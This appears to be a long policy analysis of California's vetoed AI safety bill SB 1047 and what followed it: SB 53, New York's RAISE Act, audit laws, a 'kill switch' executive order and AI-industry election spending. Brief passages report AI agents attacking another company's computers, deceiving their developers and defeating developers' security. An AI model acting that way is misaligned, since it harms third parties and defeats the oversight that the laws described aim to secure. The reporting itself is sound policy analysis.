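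Wiener's account of the process gives reason to doubt that Newsom vetoed the bill over a sincere disagreement about its design. Wiener told KQED that the governor's office did not engage with his office while the bill moved through the legislature. By contrast, Newsom said he had offered several amendments to the driverless truck bill, but its backers did not accept them. If Newsom had thought all summer that SB 1047 covered the wrong models, he could have asked Wiener to change the definition, which Wiener was already rewriting. However, Wiener had an interest in presenting himself as the reasonable party, and Newsom may have formed his view only when he received the final text.

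Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, suggested to KQED that people in Sacramento who could not predict the bill's effects may have heard so many warnings from industry that a veto seemed safer. This explanation fits Newsom's remarks in May, his worry about competitiveness and his interest in who had called last. It does not require a corrupt bargain or that he believed the prison claim. Most likely, he was already reluctant to burden the industry, and the campaign made signing look riskier to him than a veto. It is impossible to measure how much the campaign added to his reluctance, since he might have vetoed a less contested bill too.

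### What Californians thought

Both sides commissioned polls, and the results look irreconcilable.

| Poll (2024) | Sponsor | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 800 likely California voters | 77% support |
| 9 July | AI Policy Institute (AIPI) | 1,000 Californians | 59% support, 20% oppose |
| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% support, 46% oppose |
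| 11–13 September | Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 voters nationwide | 80% want Newsom to sign |
| 13–14 September | AIPI, with a critic of the bill | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% support, 25% oppose |

The May poll, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), described a proposal to make companies test their most powerful systems and guard against catastrophes such as biological weapons or a shutdown of the power grid. The description included no costs or objections, so it is hard to see why many people would oppose the proposal.

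Rosenblatt (2024) asked the Chamber's question in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*. He told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency, that small startups might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that some people expected companies to leave. He did not tell them what the bill was meant to prevent. Just before this question, they had read that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs. The new agency was still in the bill at the time, but a small startup could not have faced such a fine. A Chamber representative told The American Prospect that the question came from the bill's language on penalties.

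Respondents in May were in effect judging a law to prevent catastrophe, while those in August were judging a law that fined small businesses. Neither group had much other information, so most of them unsurprisingly followed the description they were given.

The September poll is better evidence because AIPI, a think tank that favours AI regulation, wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of it. The first question listed the bill's main duties and the Attorney General's power to sue, then gave the opponents' argument about open-source AI and the supporters' argument about weapons and cyberattacks. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported majorities in favour among Democrats, independents and Republicans.

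Even so, support was shallow, and the bill's lead was smaller when respondents heard more from its critics. When interviewers set out more of the arguments, 54 percent sided with the supporters and 28 percent with the opponents. When they named prominent people and groups on each side, the split was 48 to 33. These were different questions, so the figures do not show whether individuals changed their minds.

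Wording also changed the answers about who should regulate. In the Chamber's poll, 51 percent thought the federal government was best placed and 25 percent preferred the state. AIPI and Ball asked what California should do if Congress remained inactive, and 47 percent wanted the state to lead, while 34 percent wanted to leave it to the federal government. Both results can be true, because someone may prefer a federal law but still want a state law if there is no federal one.

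AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), conducted in July, asked about individual provisions. The shutdown capability had 73 percent support and 6 percent opposition, and holding developers of large models liable for catastrophic harm had 70 percent support and 9 percent opposition. Both were among the provisions that open-source developers and investors attacked hardest. CalCompute, which was meant to help researchers and startups, had only 54 percent support, with 35 percent unsure. The one-line descriptions left out the provisions' costs, so the survey probably overstated support, but nothing in the results suggests that the public shared the coalition's fears. AIPI's *New Poll* reported 64 percent support among voters who worked in technology, though a sample of 1,000 would contain few of them.

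On this evidence, the resistance came from organised elites (companies, investors, trade groups, professors and members of Congress) rather than the public, though it still counts as backlash under Patashnik's definition. The public also did little to offset it. In July, 34 percent were unsure whether Newsom should sign, and 47 percent said a representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote, so a governor could disappoint a majority like that with little political risk.

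### One office

Both houses passed the final bill by large margins. To defeat it on the Assembly floor, opponents would have had to win over eight more members, each with different local interests and many without an AI company in their district. Once it passed, they had to persuade only Newsom. Politico wrote, "With each vote, critics increasingly put their hopes in Newsom."

Overriding the veto required two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The bill had won 48 and 30 votes in August, which was enough in the Senate but six short in the Assembly. An override was possible in principle, since sixteen Assembly seats had recorded neither a yes nor a no. But overrides are unusual, and many Democrats who voted for the bill would have been much less willing to fight a governor of their own party over it.

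The large margins may also overstate how strongly legislators supported the bill. A member who expects a veto can vote yes, please the bill's supporters and leave the governor to deal with the industry. Nobody has shown that members did this, but Politico described the veto as one of Newsom's least surprising decisions of the year, so members had reason to expect it.

A governor is a good target for organised opposition for other reasons too. Newsom was responsible for the whole state's budget, which made the industry's warnings about jobs and taxes more relevant to him than to most legislators. He also decided alone and within a month, so a few trusted callers could matter more than they would in a chamber of 80. Members of the public could not easily reach him this way, and polls suggest they made little effort to.

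Opponents can sometimes stop a bill without a veto. The journalism bills, on which Google spent far more, died in the legislature in August 2024 after the company made a deal with lawmakers. But a veto is especially useful to a group that has already lost in the legislature. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill to protect children from unsafe companion chatbots. Its sponsor, Common Sense Media, blamed a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" by technology companies in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025). By then Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator were backing an effort to persuade New York Governor Kathy Hochul to veto an AI safety bill passed by her legislature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). New York enacted a version of that bill anyway.

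## SB 53 and other later laws with a different design

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills on catastrophic risk, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing such risks and lets the state fine them if they don't follow those plans. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, and Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states.

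SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same author, went to the same governor and drew many of the same lobbyists. If SB 1047's provisions caused its defeat, a bill without them should have done better, and SB 53 did. But other circumstances had also changed by then.

### The two designs compared

| Feature | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and of some fine-tuned versions | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
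| Duties before release | Test for critical harm, take reasonable care, and withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model; no ban on release |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care, including for derivatives; Attorney General could seek damages | No new duty of care; existing negligence law still applies |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None; developers describe how they use outside evaluators |
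| Full shutdown | Required for models the developer controls | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the Attorney General | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people face imminent death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents |
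| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent; mostly only after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no harm needed |
| CalCompute | A plan, if a later budget act paid for it | The same, with a report due by 1 January 2027 |

The right-hand column follows the enacted text, which AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

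SB 53 requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, according to the staff analysis in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). It contains no safety standard that a court could apply to a developer's conduct. A company that honestly described weak precautions and then carried them out would comply. It could also weaken its framework later, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

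This removed almost everything startups had feared in 2024. A small company that trained a model above the computation threshold would mainly have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the thresholds each year, but only the legislature can change them.

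SB 53 also benefited open-source developers. In the earlier example, a criminal used company B's fine-tuned version of company A's open-weight model to cause $600 million of damage to a power grid. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have argued that A had failed to take reasonable care. Under SB 53, A would have broken the law only if it had ignored its own framework, misled the public about it or missed a required report. The attack might not count as a catastrophe under SB 53, which requires more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

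SB 53 is stricter than the bill Newsom vetoed in one respect. It allows a fine of up to $1 million when a developer skips testing promised in its own plan, even if no harm results, whereas SB 1047's final text allowed no fine in that case. If the tests would cost $1 million and the developer thinks it has a one in five chance of being fined, its expected fine is at most $200,000, so skipping them still saves money. The committee's staff called the new penalties "much more lenient", and they are much smaller. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion in computation.

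Several terms of SB 53 match requests by Anthropic that Wiener had refused in 2024. Companies have 15 days to report most incidents, cloud providers do not have to check their customers' identities, whistleblower protections do not cover contractors, and there is no catch-all category of "other grave harms". The state can punish a company before anyone is hurt, but only for failures such as a missing or ignored framework, a false statement or an unreported incident, which is close to the limit Anthropic had proposed. Wiener may have learned from the earlier negotiations which terms a developer would accept. The same facts also fit a less flattering reading, that the law changes little for a company already doing what it requires.

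### Li's expert group

Fei-Fei Li co-led the group that Newsom had announced on the day of the veto. Her co-leads were Jennifer Chayes, dean of Berkeley's College of Computing, Data Science, and Society, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented the group's conclusions on 17 June 2025, following a draft in March.

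They did not endorse any bill, but they recommended that the state protect whistleblowers, encourage outside evaluation, set up a system for reporting incidents and require companies to disclose more about risks and safety practices. They summed up this approach as "trust but verify". They also advised legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of older technologies such as search engines.

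Newsom had asked for rules with an empirical basis, and the group defined evidence more broadly than many opponents of SB 1047 had. It argued that legislators can rely on simulations, historical cases and scientific reasoning as well as on harm that has already happened. For example, nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. The group's main cautionary example was the tobacco industry, which had suppressed research on its own products. After this, it was harder for opponents to dismiss a law as unscientific on the grounds that the catastrophe it addressed had not yet happened.

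The group included people from both sides of the 2024 dispute. Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley professor who had helped organise the letter asking for a veto, was a senior adviser. Ion Stoica, another organiser of the letter, reviewed the draft, as did Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had supported SB 1047.

Bringing in Li, a former opponent, probably changed the politics by shifting what people could argue about. In 2024 members of Congress had cited her against SB 1047. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups cited her group's report against parts of SB 53, asking Wiener to align the bill better with its findings. Their complaint was narrower than in 2024, when they had claimed that no clarification could repair SB 1047. Supporters also cited the report. Economic Security California Action, which had criticised the choice of Li after the veto, co-sponsored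 SB 53 and joined in presenting the bill as an application of the report.

Newsom also needed a way to sign a Wiener bill on frontier models without appearing to admit that his veto had been a mistake, and a report he had commissioned gave him one. Li's own influence is less clear, since a group led by other academics might have recommended much the same.

The legislature did not follow the report closely. Li's group had stressed independent evaluation, but legislators removed the audits that an earlier version of SB 53 would have required from 2030. The group had also cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size, but the final law uses one. The report seems to have mattered more for the legitimacy it gave the law than for its specific recommendations.

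### Who supported and opposed SB 53

Anthropic supported SB 53 with much less hesitation than it had shown over SB 1047 in August 2024. The company wrote that the bill formalised practices it and other leading developers already followed, and that without a law, competition might tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes. Shen and Lim, in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, described AI companies as divided over the law and noted that Anthropic would still have preferred a consistent federal approach.

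Labour unions, children's advocates, AI safety groups and the University of California also supported the bill. CalCompute may have helped win the university's support, because under the law the state should place the cluster within the university if possible, and the university may accept donations for it. Unions received three of the fourteen seats on the body that plans the cluster. Neither benefit was large, and these groups may have had other reasons for their support.

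Several trade associations that had opposed SB 1047 also opposed SB 53. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless Wiener made further changes.

Wiener had already made many changes to SB 53. The September amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the audits and the Attorney General's power to redefine who was covered. The three associations thanked him for the improvements but objected that a "paperwork error" could bring a $1 million fine. They asked for 60 days to correct violations and said existing law already protected whistleblowers. They also wanted the bill to state that developers were not responsible for models that others had substantially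 modified, a complaint that dated from the fight over SB 1047.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) quotes a letter from Chamber of Progress calling the bill's definition of catastrophic risk vague and its safety duties impractical. The group also criticized a $100 million computing-cost threshold that was no longer in the bill. It may not have had time to revise the letter, since the new text had appeared only days earlier.

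The legislature's votes changed less than the bill did.

| Vote | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, May | 32–1 | 37–0 |
| Assembly, end of session | 48–16 | 45–7 |
| Senate, final | 30–9 | 29–8 |

The 2025 Assembly count is the one Senate staff printed that night, before the roll call was available. The final Senate count comes from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Fewer Assembly members voted no than in 2024, but the final Senate votes on the two bills were almost identical, even though SB 53 had no shutdown duty, no audits and no ban on release. The weaker design therefore seems to have mattered most to Newsom and some of the companies. Few senators needed it to vote yes, and those who voted no probably had objections it did not address.

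### Why the comparison is not a clean experiment

In SB 53, Wiener changed nearly every contested provision of SB 1047 at once. Even if design alone explained the different outcome, comparing the two bills would not show whether Newsom would have accepted audits without a duty of care, or a shutdown requirement without audits or a duty of care.

The technology had also advanced. In a section of their report on changes since the veto, Bommasani and colleagues noted that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and that Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need for them. They thought the evidence that models could help novices with weapons had grown even in the three months between their draft and final reports. Some people who called the risk hypothetical in 2024 might have accepted a stricter bill a year later.

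A transparency law had probably become less burdensome for the companies. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, so a requirement to publish one would continue what they were already doing. The argument for waiting for federal action had also weakened, because the federal government had rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI and House Republicans were trying to block state laws without replacing them with a national one.

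SB 1047 made SB 53 look milder. Wiener had called the first bill "light touch" in 2024 and persuaded few of its critics. When the Assembly committee's staff called SB 53 "very light-touch" and "much narrower than its predecessor", readers had a stricter bill to compare it with. A failed bill could plausibly help a later one this way, but only if people remember the first bill as too strong.

MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes Wiener as wanting both more transparency and "an industrial policy for AI". He was giving the industry and researchers a reason to support the new bill, as well as removing reasons to oppose it.

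The comparison helps to assess Newsom's veto message, in which he complained that SB 1047 selected models by size and might miss small but dangerous ones. SB 53 uses the same computation threshold and adds one for revenue, so it still would not cover the earlier example of a biology model trained for $1 million. The legislature admitted in the law's findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The trade associations raised the same objection as Newsom in 2025, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. Newsom signed SB 53 despite this gap. He may have minded it less in a law that cost companies little, or it may never have been his main reason for the veto.

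### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. It was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation, and prohibited them from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The California Assembly committee noted that the act's penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

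Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing nearly all of it with language based on SB 53. The legislature resisted, and the two sides settled on a version that used SB 53 as its base. Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators pass the agreed amendments in the new year.

The amendments to New York's law removed the ban on deploying dangerous models, replaced the $100 million test with California's $500 million revenue threshold, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The law still requires more of developers than California's does. They must report incidents within 72 hours, describe their safety measures "in detail", and help fund a new state office that oversees them. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

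As with SB 1047, the strictest provisions passed the legislature, and the main obstacle was the governor. Hochul negotiated over them instead of vetoing the bill, and unlike Colorado's governor, she settled the main terms before signing.

SB 53 had mixed effects on the New York law. It gave Hochul an alternative that Newsom had already accepted, which probably made it easier for her to insist on a weaker text. It also gave New York's legislators a minimum to which they could add stricter rules. Without SB 53, Hochul might have vetoed the bill or signed something stronger.

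### Audits and the shutdown idea return

Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering annual audits by outside organisations. In July 2026, Illinois adopted an audit requirement in SB 315, ten months after California dropped one from its own bill.

Newsom signed two more AI laws on September 9: SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had chaired the committee that examined SB 53. SB 53 largely lets companies assess themselves, but Bauer-Kahan said the industry could not be expected to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

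Neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 requires an AI company to hire an auditor. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains how the two laws work. AB 1405 creates a public register, and from 2029 only registered auditors may audit the controls that companies need to comply with state AI law. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or take a job in which a financial interest could impair their judgement. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of state-approved "independent verification organizations", which must show that they know how to assess AI risks. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, the fact that its developer had such an audit is relevant but does not decide the case.

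Newsom's office called the laws the first of their kind, but the law firm WilmerHale counted California third, after Connecticut and Virginia (Mondaq, 2026).

The new laws create a group that could benefit from stricter rules later, because audit firms that pay to register and train staff will have a commercial reason to want mandatory audits. SB 1047 had no comparable defenders in 2024 because nobody yet made money from its requirements. Whether enough firms register to matter politically will depend partly on how many companies choose to be audited.

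The Business Software Alliance, which had opposed SB 53, opposed these bills too. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), it argued that California was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still being developed. OpenAI supported both bills. In 2024 it had told Wiener to leave frontier safety to the federal government, and it still wanted Congress to pass mandatory national requirements, but it no longer treated that as a reason to oppose a state law. These laws were easier to support than SB 1047 because they placed duties on auditors and gave audited developers something useful in court.

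Nine days later Newsom issued an order to speed up both laws. It also asked officials and outside experts to consider stricter measures by 16 November: placing verifiers inside AI companies, having someone independent check the frameworks published under SB 53, and requiring companies to build an emergency shutoff. SB 1047 would already have required developers to be able to shut down their models, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) pointed out. The order did not require this, and Newsom admitted that "kill switch" means different things to different people, according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*.

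Newsom also repeated the method behind SB 53 by choosing a new group of experts. Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) lists them as Jason Goldman, a former White House official; Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute. Hadfield had reviewed a draft of the 2025 report.

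### What the narrower design cost

The first argument that SB 53 gave up what mattered is that nobody outside the company has to check its work. A developer writes its own framework, decides whether it has followed it, and reports on the result. It must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it may report that they weren't involved at all. Even if the Attorney General finds a violation, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue. The law also lets a developer release a model that its own tests show is dangerous, unless the developer promised otherwise in its framework.

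The narrower definition of an incident also had a drawback that became visible within a year. The September 2025 amendments limited some categories of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm. Under the enacted text, a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts only if it kills or injures someone. An attack by AI agents on another company's computers, like the one on Hugging Face in July 2026, would probably not have counted unless the agents had also deceived their developer in a way that raised the risk of a catastrophe. Under SB 1047, the developer would probably have had to report it within 72 hours. In his order, Newsom asked the experts to widen the definition to include such attacks, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

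The opposite view is that SB 53 made the later steps possible. The law required companies to write frameworks, follow them and tell the truth about them, and the proposal to have independent organisations verify those frameworks would make little sense without it. Newsom and the companies also saw that a state law on catastrophic risk could take effect without driving the industry out of California, and by 2026 he was recommending SB 53 as a model for the whole country.

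The order of events fits this view, but it would be much the same if SB 53 had contributed little. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), Newsom justified the new measures by pointing to people who had apparently tried to make bioweapons with AI and to AI agents that had defeated their developers' security. Those incidents could have led to demands for audits and a shutdown mechanism even if SB 53 had never passed. The argument is strongest for verification, which builds directly on the frameworks, and weakest for the shutdown mechanism, which has no basis in SB 53.

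SB 1047 would have required annual audits from January 2026, but in September 2026 California was still deciding who could be an auditor and did not generally require frontier developers to hire one. If Newsom had signed the bill, the audits might have started on time, or the companies that opposed them might have persuaded the legislature to postpone them, as businesses in Colorado did with the duties they disliked.

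## What the two sides became after the veto

Any lasting political change from the fight over SB 1047 should show in organisations that outlasted the bill. At first the investors seemed ready to withdraw from the debate. In December 2024 Martin Casado, the Andreessen Horowitz partner whom Ng had thanked for organising opposition, claimed to be tired of venture capitalists leading the debate on regulation, according to *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024). Eight months later his firm helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million.

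Between those two dates the argument had moved to Washington, where several opponents of SB 1047 had said it belonged.

### Attempts to override state law

In 2025 House Republicans proposed to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, and Senator Ted Cruz tried to keep a similar provision in the Senate's version of the party's main budget bill. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI supported the ban, according to Fortune (2025). Many Republicans did not support it. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision, according to nomadsvagabonds in *The $100 Million Tell*.

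On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which instructed the Department of Justice to sue states whose AI laws it considered "onerous" and in conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the effect depends on what the department wins in court. Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’* (2026) pointed out that any later president could withdraw the instruction. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after the order.

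Wiener thought it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do the same, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He suggested SB 53 as a national standard. Representative Obernolte had a draft framework, but Congress had passed no national law by the November elections. In late September, leading AI executives had met Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

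Congress's inaction had helped the opponents of SB 1047 in 2024, because it left companies with no binding safety rules. Once California and New York had laws on frontier AI, the same inaction left those laws in place. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a minority can block either federal safety rules or preemption of state laws. Companies that wanted one light national rule now had to win votes in Congress, which is harder than stopping a bill.

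### Leading the Future

Leading the Future was meant to win those votes. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity, and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale launched it in August 2025 as a network of nonprofits and super PACs. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. One arm, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. A nonprofit called Build American AI can run issue ads without naming its donors.

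Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each in 2025, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them, according to HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported that Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in early 2026. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, put the two men's total spending on the elections at $116 million, but most of that went to support Republicans, so the total is a poor measure of how much they cared about AI rules.

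The network planned to spend up to $125 million on candidates of either party who wanted a single national approach to AI regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Its ads were to cover issues voters cared about, such as immigration and jobs, and might not mention AI.

The network's first big target was Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. It announced in November 2025, before Hochul signed the act, that it would oppose him, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (2026). Its advertisements attacked his earlier job at Palantir, a software company whose work for immigration enforcement is unpopular with Democrats. Lonsdale, one of the network's founding donors, co-founded Palantir. Bores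 lost the Democratic primary in June 2026, although Public First, a rival network that favours regulation, spent nearly twice as much on his behalf.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) compared the two networks after the November elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wanted | Light national rules | Stricter oversight |
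| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |
| Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future has the better success rate, 85 percent against 59, but that is weak evidence of influence because a group can raise its rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Much of the network's money went to safe seats. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, relaying a report by WIRED, reported that most of the network's candidates in competitive races lost. In South Carolina, American Mission and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

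Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee their support on policy either. The network spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who became Florida's governor-elect and then supported state AI regulations that the network's donors opposed. The money may still have bought access to legislators or made some of them reluctant to sponsor a bill like Bores's, and neither effect would appear in election results.

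Other opponents of SB 1047 spent their money on California politics. Meta put $20 million into a super PAC for the state. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reports that Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20 percent of the contributions to outside groups active in California's 2026 legislative races. The companies also wanted to influence bills on data centres, so not all of this money was about safety law.

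### Did the network grow out of the SB 1047 campaign?

Two of Leading the Future's founding backers are its clearest link to the fight over SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz had led the investors' campaign against the bill, and Conway had also opposed it. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* (2025) treated the 2024 campaign as part of the network's record and reported that the network intended to start work that year in California and New York, the two states with the most important frontier AI bills.

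The same article gives good reasons to think the idea for Leading the Future came from elsewhere. The group copied Fairshake, a group of super PACs funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake spent about $135 million in the 2024 elections, often on advertisements that never mentioned crypto, and won almost all of its races. Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, had been Fairshake's spokesman. Chris Lehane, who had directed much of the political work at Coinbase, one of Fairshake's main donors, had moved to OpenAI and took part in early talks about an AI version. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) dates the AI industry's heavy political spending from late 2024, when companies and executives began giving large sums to Trump's incoming administration.

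The choice of target also fits badly with the idea that the network was continuing the 2024 fight. Wiener had written the bill that investors attacked all summer, and he was running for an open seat in the same election as Bores, yet Leading the Future apparently did not campaign against him. It may have seen no point, since his November rival, a progressive backed by labour unions, was unlikely to be friendlier to the industry.

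The failure of the ten-year ban probably explains the timing better. The Senate rejected the ban in July 2025, and the network appeared the next month, aiming to elect a Congress that would pass a national rule. Investors had learned from SB 1047 how close a state could come to regulating frontier models, and had practised organising against such a law. But they would have had reasons to spend money on the 2026 elections even if Wiener had never introduced the bill, because New York, Colorado and other states were writing AI laws of their own. The bill did not make these donors opponents, though it probably made them somewhat better prepared.

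### A funded side for regulation

In 2024, SB 1047's supporters included professors, actors, employees of AI companies and several advocacy groups, but they had no election fund. By 2026 they had Public First, run by Brad Carson, a former Democratic member of Congress, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. It originally aimed to raise $50 million. Anthropic pledged $20 million in February 2026. Public First Action, one of Public First's organisations, went on to raise $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

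Anthropic had only hesitantly approved of SB 1047, but two years later it was giving about $40 million to an organisation that wants stricter rules. Political scientists would call this a constituency, though a fragile one. Half the organisation's money comes from Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and already does much of what such rules would require. If Anthropic decided that regulation no longer suited it, the organisation would have to find another large donor quickly.

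The industry's political campaign also created some opponents. Public First began as a response to Leading the Future, and Bores's defeat seems to have helped it more than hurt it. According to NDTV Profit, the result mobilised AI safety advocates and caused such an outcry among OpenAI's employees that Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million.

The connection to SB 1047 is more direct on this side than on the other. Public First Action spent more than $3 million to support Wiener's campaign for the House seat Nancy Pelosi was giving up. His critics used the donation to portray him as too close to the technology industry. According to Entrevue, a French magazine, he replied that the group had backed him because he was the first elected official in the country to introduce AI regulation and get it adopted. Colorado's AI act in fact became law more than a year before SB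 53, but Wiener's two bills are still an obvious reason for the group to back him.

Wiener won the District 11 race against the San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan, who conceded on 4 November 2026 with 44 percent of the votes counted so far to his 55, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*. Pelosi, who had called SB 1047 "ill informed" in 2024, had endorsed Chan in May. She mainly cited her long habit of supporting women and Chan's experience as an immigrant, and nothing suggests that the bill influenced her choice.

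Wiener had support for reasons other than AI safety, so his victory was not a referendum on it. He had written more than 100 laws, many of them on housing and gay and transgender rights, and the state and local Democratic parties endorsed him. Some wealthy technology leaders also backed his campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026). But his programme for Congress resembles SB 1047 on a national scale, with a federal regulator, compulsory testing and audits, protection for whistleblowers and an emergency stop for dangerous models. He also opposes any broad federal law that would prevent California from legislating. Public First also helped Manny Rutinel, who had promoted AI regulation in Colorado's legislature, win a House seat.

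### Where the 2024 coalition came apart

The trade associations that fought SB 1047 have hardly changed their positions. The other opponents turned out to have less in common than they seemed to in August 2024.

Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, had criticised the bill and signed the congressional letter asking for a veto. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development, Khanna demanded "liability or criminal sanction" for companies whose AI systems do illegal things, and a ban on AI that improves itself. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* quoted both demands. The final text of SB 1047 contained no criminal penalty and no limit on self-improving AI, so he now wants stricter rules than those in the bill he opposed. The two positions can be consistent, because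 he favoured federal rules in the 2024 letter and is presumably now asking for a federal law. But he can no longer easily share his colleagues' earlier complaint that the harms are hypothetical.

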